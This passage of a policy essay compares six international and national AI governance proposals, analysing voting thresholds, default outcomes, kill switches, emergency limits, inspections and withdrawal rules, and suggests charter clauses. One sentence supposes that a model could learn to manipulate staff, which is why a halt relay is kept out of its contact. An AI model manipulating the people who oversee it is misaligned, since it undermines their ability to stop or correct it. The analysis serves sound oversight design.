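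Suppose eight founders vote to halt a run and the United States votes to continue. The motion fails, but one of the eight may be able to switch the computers off anyway. The draft leaves open whether that would breach the treaty and who could switch them back on. If restarting is an ordinary decision, the United States could order it the same day. A switch that required any four founders to act together would fit the rest of the proposal better, because deployment needs six of the nine, so any four can already block it.

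The plan for encrypted weights matches the voting rule better, because any four founders can block a model's deployment or its unlocking. But once the model is running, those four can't lock it again unless the system needs fresh keys at regular intervals. The draft treaty in the appendix mentions neither the switches nor the encryption, so governments that signed it as written would have only their votes.

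The draft has two smaller gaps that also concern defaults. It doesn't specify which standing applies if a vote on a non-member's good standing fails, so a country suspected of secret training could keep or lose its benefits depending on the motion's wording. Members must also agree by supermajority on a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a developer needs as its models become more capable. The draft doesn't make clear whether training could begin before they agree.

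### A halt as the default

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft agreement in November 2025. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier that year. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval, and people can keep using existing models.

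In MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council of the United States and China would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of a technical body headed by a director-general. Other states could join the council later, though it might only ever have these two members. With two members, it is easy to see which outcome each clause favours when they disagree.

| Decision | Result if the two governments disagree | Outcome favoured |
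|---|---|---|
| Allow training above 10²⁴ operations | The ban stays | Halt |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The run doesn't start | Halt |
| Pause a run already under way | The run continues if either government vetoes the pause | Training |
| Keep an emergency restriction after thirty days | The old limit returns | Training |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | No inspection | The suspected government |
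| Amend the agreement | The text stays the same | Whatever is in force |

The third row depends on how one reads the draft. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but council members can veto its decisions, with no stated exception for pauses. If the veto covers pauses, a government could block a pause of its own run after a bad test. Starting a run would take both governments, and stopping it would require both to accept the pause, so the thresholds would add up to four instead of the matching sum of three. If an inspector could withdraw approval during a run, one government would be enough to stop it, but the draft is unclear on this.

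The emergency power has a similar weakness. When inaction poses a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

Suppose a new training method makes runs of 5 × 10²³ operations dangerous, and the director-general lowers the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³. If one government refuses to confirm the change, such runs become legal again on day 31, although either government's inspectors can still refuse to approve them. This protection is missing if the method makes much smaller runs dangerous. If the director-general lowers the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ and the change lapses, runs between those two levels no longer need to be reported to anyone. The draft doesn't state whether the director-general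 may issue the same change again.

A fixed limit also becomes looser without any vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft restricts research into better training methods partly to prevent this, but if the restriction only partly works, a deadlock on the council will leave in place a limit that allows more capable systems to be trained each year.

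The inspection rule is the most surprising, because Scher and colleagues model it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspections go ahead by default and the accused state has no vote. Their draft requires the council's consensus, with no exception for an accused member, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each government would still gather its own intelligence and receive all the technical body's information, which partly makes up for the veto.

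If the council deadlocks, the remaining ways to stop a run are harsher. The draft lets any party act alone on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, starting with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, using sabotage or military strikes. The council reviews the action for compliance but needn't approve it in advance. A government that can't get an inspection might therefore attack a data centre on uncertain evidence. Making inspections easier to start would reduce that danger.

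Appointing the director-general and adopting the budget also require consensus. If the two governments can't agree on a successor, nobody may be left to use the emergency power. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus for amendments protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That is a good reason to require both governments' agreement to loosen a limit, but not to tighten one.

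### A limit that ends unless members extend it

Most proposals cover starting a halt in more detail than ending one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arms-control and environmental agreements and finds that none had specific criteria for when its purpose had been achieved. Most dealt mainly with how a dissatisfied state could leave. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any party could go further and end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, as Japan eventually did.

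Finke proposes that NATO's members and China limit the computation used for training for five years. Meanwhile a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the limit for two years or end it.

They might agree on neither. The agreement is meant to end after five years, so the limit would then presumably lapse, and a state that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposal. Cautious states might accept weak conditions to avoid this, as the setter model predicts when members fear the fallback. Finke notes part of the problem, which is that developers who expect a time limit to lapse could use the wait to prepare for larger runs.

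Simply removing the end date would make the limit too hard to lift. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, parties can end a treaty that has no termination clause if they all consent, so one state could keep the limit in place after the danger had passed. Finke suggests letting a subset of the signatories approve the next phase. A charter could combine this with a safer default by keeping the limit in force until, for example, seven of nine states agreed that the conditions had been met.

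The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke lets members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider starts catching up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. The shorter period makes joining less risky for each state but gives the remaining members less time to respond when one leaves.

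### A national project, private companies and an early consortium

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the most detailed stop rules. It assumes that the US government has taken control of frontier development. A board of technical experts would have to approve progress by supermajority before and after initial training, before internal use, and whenever a model gained new permissions. If the vote failed, the project would wait.

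Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and serious concerns would reach the board within several more hours. The President could also order a halt, which would go through the same colleague because the data centres would be cut off from outside networks and could not be shut down remotely.

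In this design, whoever has the formal right to stop also has the physical control to do it, but the default after the first few hours is unclear. Extending a pause needs increasingly senior approval, while resuming needs a supermajority of the board. Suppose the board has five members, like the US nuclear safety bodies that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as models, and needs four votes to resume. If three members want to resume and two want to extend the pause, neither side has enough votes. The charter should state that the pause continues until the board approves resumption. It should also settle whether the board can overrule the President's halt, which the proposal leaves open.

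*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave AGI development to one or more companies with shareholders around the world. Some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others only one, so a foreign government might own a large stake but have little voting power. Development would continue by default, but the host government could block a product or shut development down. The paper sets no voting threshold for shareholders or other states to halt development.

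However, Bostrom also describes a switch that works by renewal. A group of countries would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. In one version, no country could stop the computers alone, but any two thirds of the group could. With nine countries, the data centres would need four messages to keep running, so six countries could stop them by staying silent. In a system like this with nine countries, those two numbers always add up to ten, because every missing message counts towards a halt.

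The switch is meant to deter the host government from seizing the company, but a council could use the same mechanism to stop dangerous runs by requiring seven messages instead of four. Any three states could then stop a run without proposing a motion. The council would need backup channels, because a broken connection would count as a vote to stop.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the oldest of the six proposals, would ban advanced training everywhere except in one secure international facility. The facility would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop building if it couldn't prove them safe. This is a cautious default, but the paper names no governing body or voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide whether a proof was good enough.

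### The answers side by side

| Proposal | If no vote passes | To start | To stop | Who proposes | Who can block a start | To change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A run under way continues | Run: simple majority. Deployment: two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Simple majority, or a kill switch with no stated number | Not stated | The United States, or any four founders for deployment | Two thirds of votes |
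| Scher and colleagues | The ban on large runs stays | Both governments' inspectors, for medium runs | Technical body, subject to either government's veto | Developers report runs, director-general proposes new limits | Either government | Both governments |
| Finke | The limit probably ends after five years | Agreed conditions, or expiry | Agreement to extend the limit | A new organisation | Any party, but only until expiry | Not stated |
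| Hastings-Woodhouse | The model waits at the checkpoint | Supermajority of the board | One staff member or the President | Technical teams | A minority of the board, size not stated | Not stated, though Congress would grant the board's powers |
| Bostrom | The company continues | The company | The host government, or enough countries withholding messages | The company | The host government | Not stated |
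| Hausenloy and colleagues | The ban outside the facility stays | Proof of safety, judge not named | Lack of proof | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Recurring faults and clauses that would mend them

Several drafts cover starting an activity in more detail than stopping it. A council of nine could cover both with the clause from the relabelling test, which lets training continue only while at least seven members support it. For the draft by Scher and colleagues, an equivalent clause would let either government's inspectors withdraw approval at any time, and no one could veto the resulting pause.

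Proposals that include kill switches often don't say how the vote controls them. A charter could specify that "the switches operate on signed instructions from any three members, and restarting requires seven." The members should test the switches regularly, because a host government could disconnect them before they were needed. The members also need a way to stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would require monitoring both the training and the use of models, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models.

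Temporary restrictions tend to lapse, allowing the activity to resume. Requiring unanimity to lift an emergency limit would give one official too much power, because a single government could make the limit permanent. A better clause would be: "An emergency restriction lapses after thirty days unless three members confirm it. Once confirmed, it stays until seven vote to lift it." In a two-member council, one government could confirm the restriction and both would have to agree to lift it. Either could use this power to slow its rival, but the limit would also bind its own laboratories.

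An accused state should not be able to veto an inspection or leave the inspectors without a leader. In the US–China council, excluding the accused state from the vote would let the other government start an inspection alone, so the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year in each country would still be useful. The current director-general and budget should stay in place until the council agrees on replacements.

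Few drafts say who can call a vote on a halt, and several don't say how members can change the stop rule. Two more sentences would fill both gaps: "Any member may propose a halt, and the council shall vote within 24 hours. Raising the number of votes needed to stop a run requires eight votes." If waiting a day would be too dangerous, the run should pause until the council has voted.
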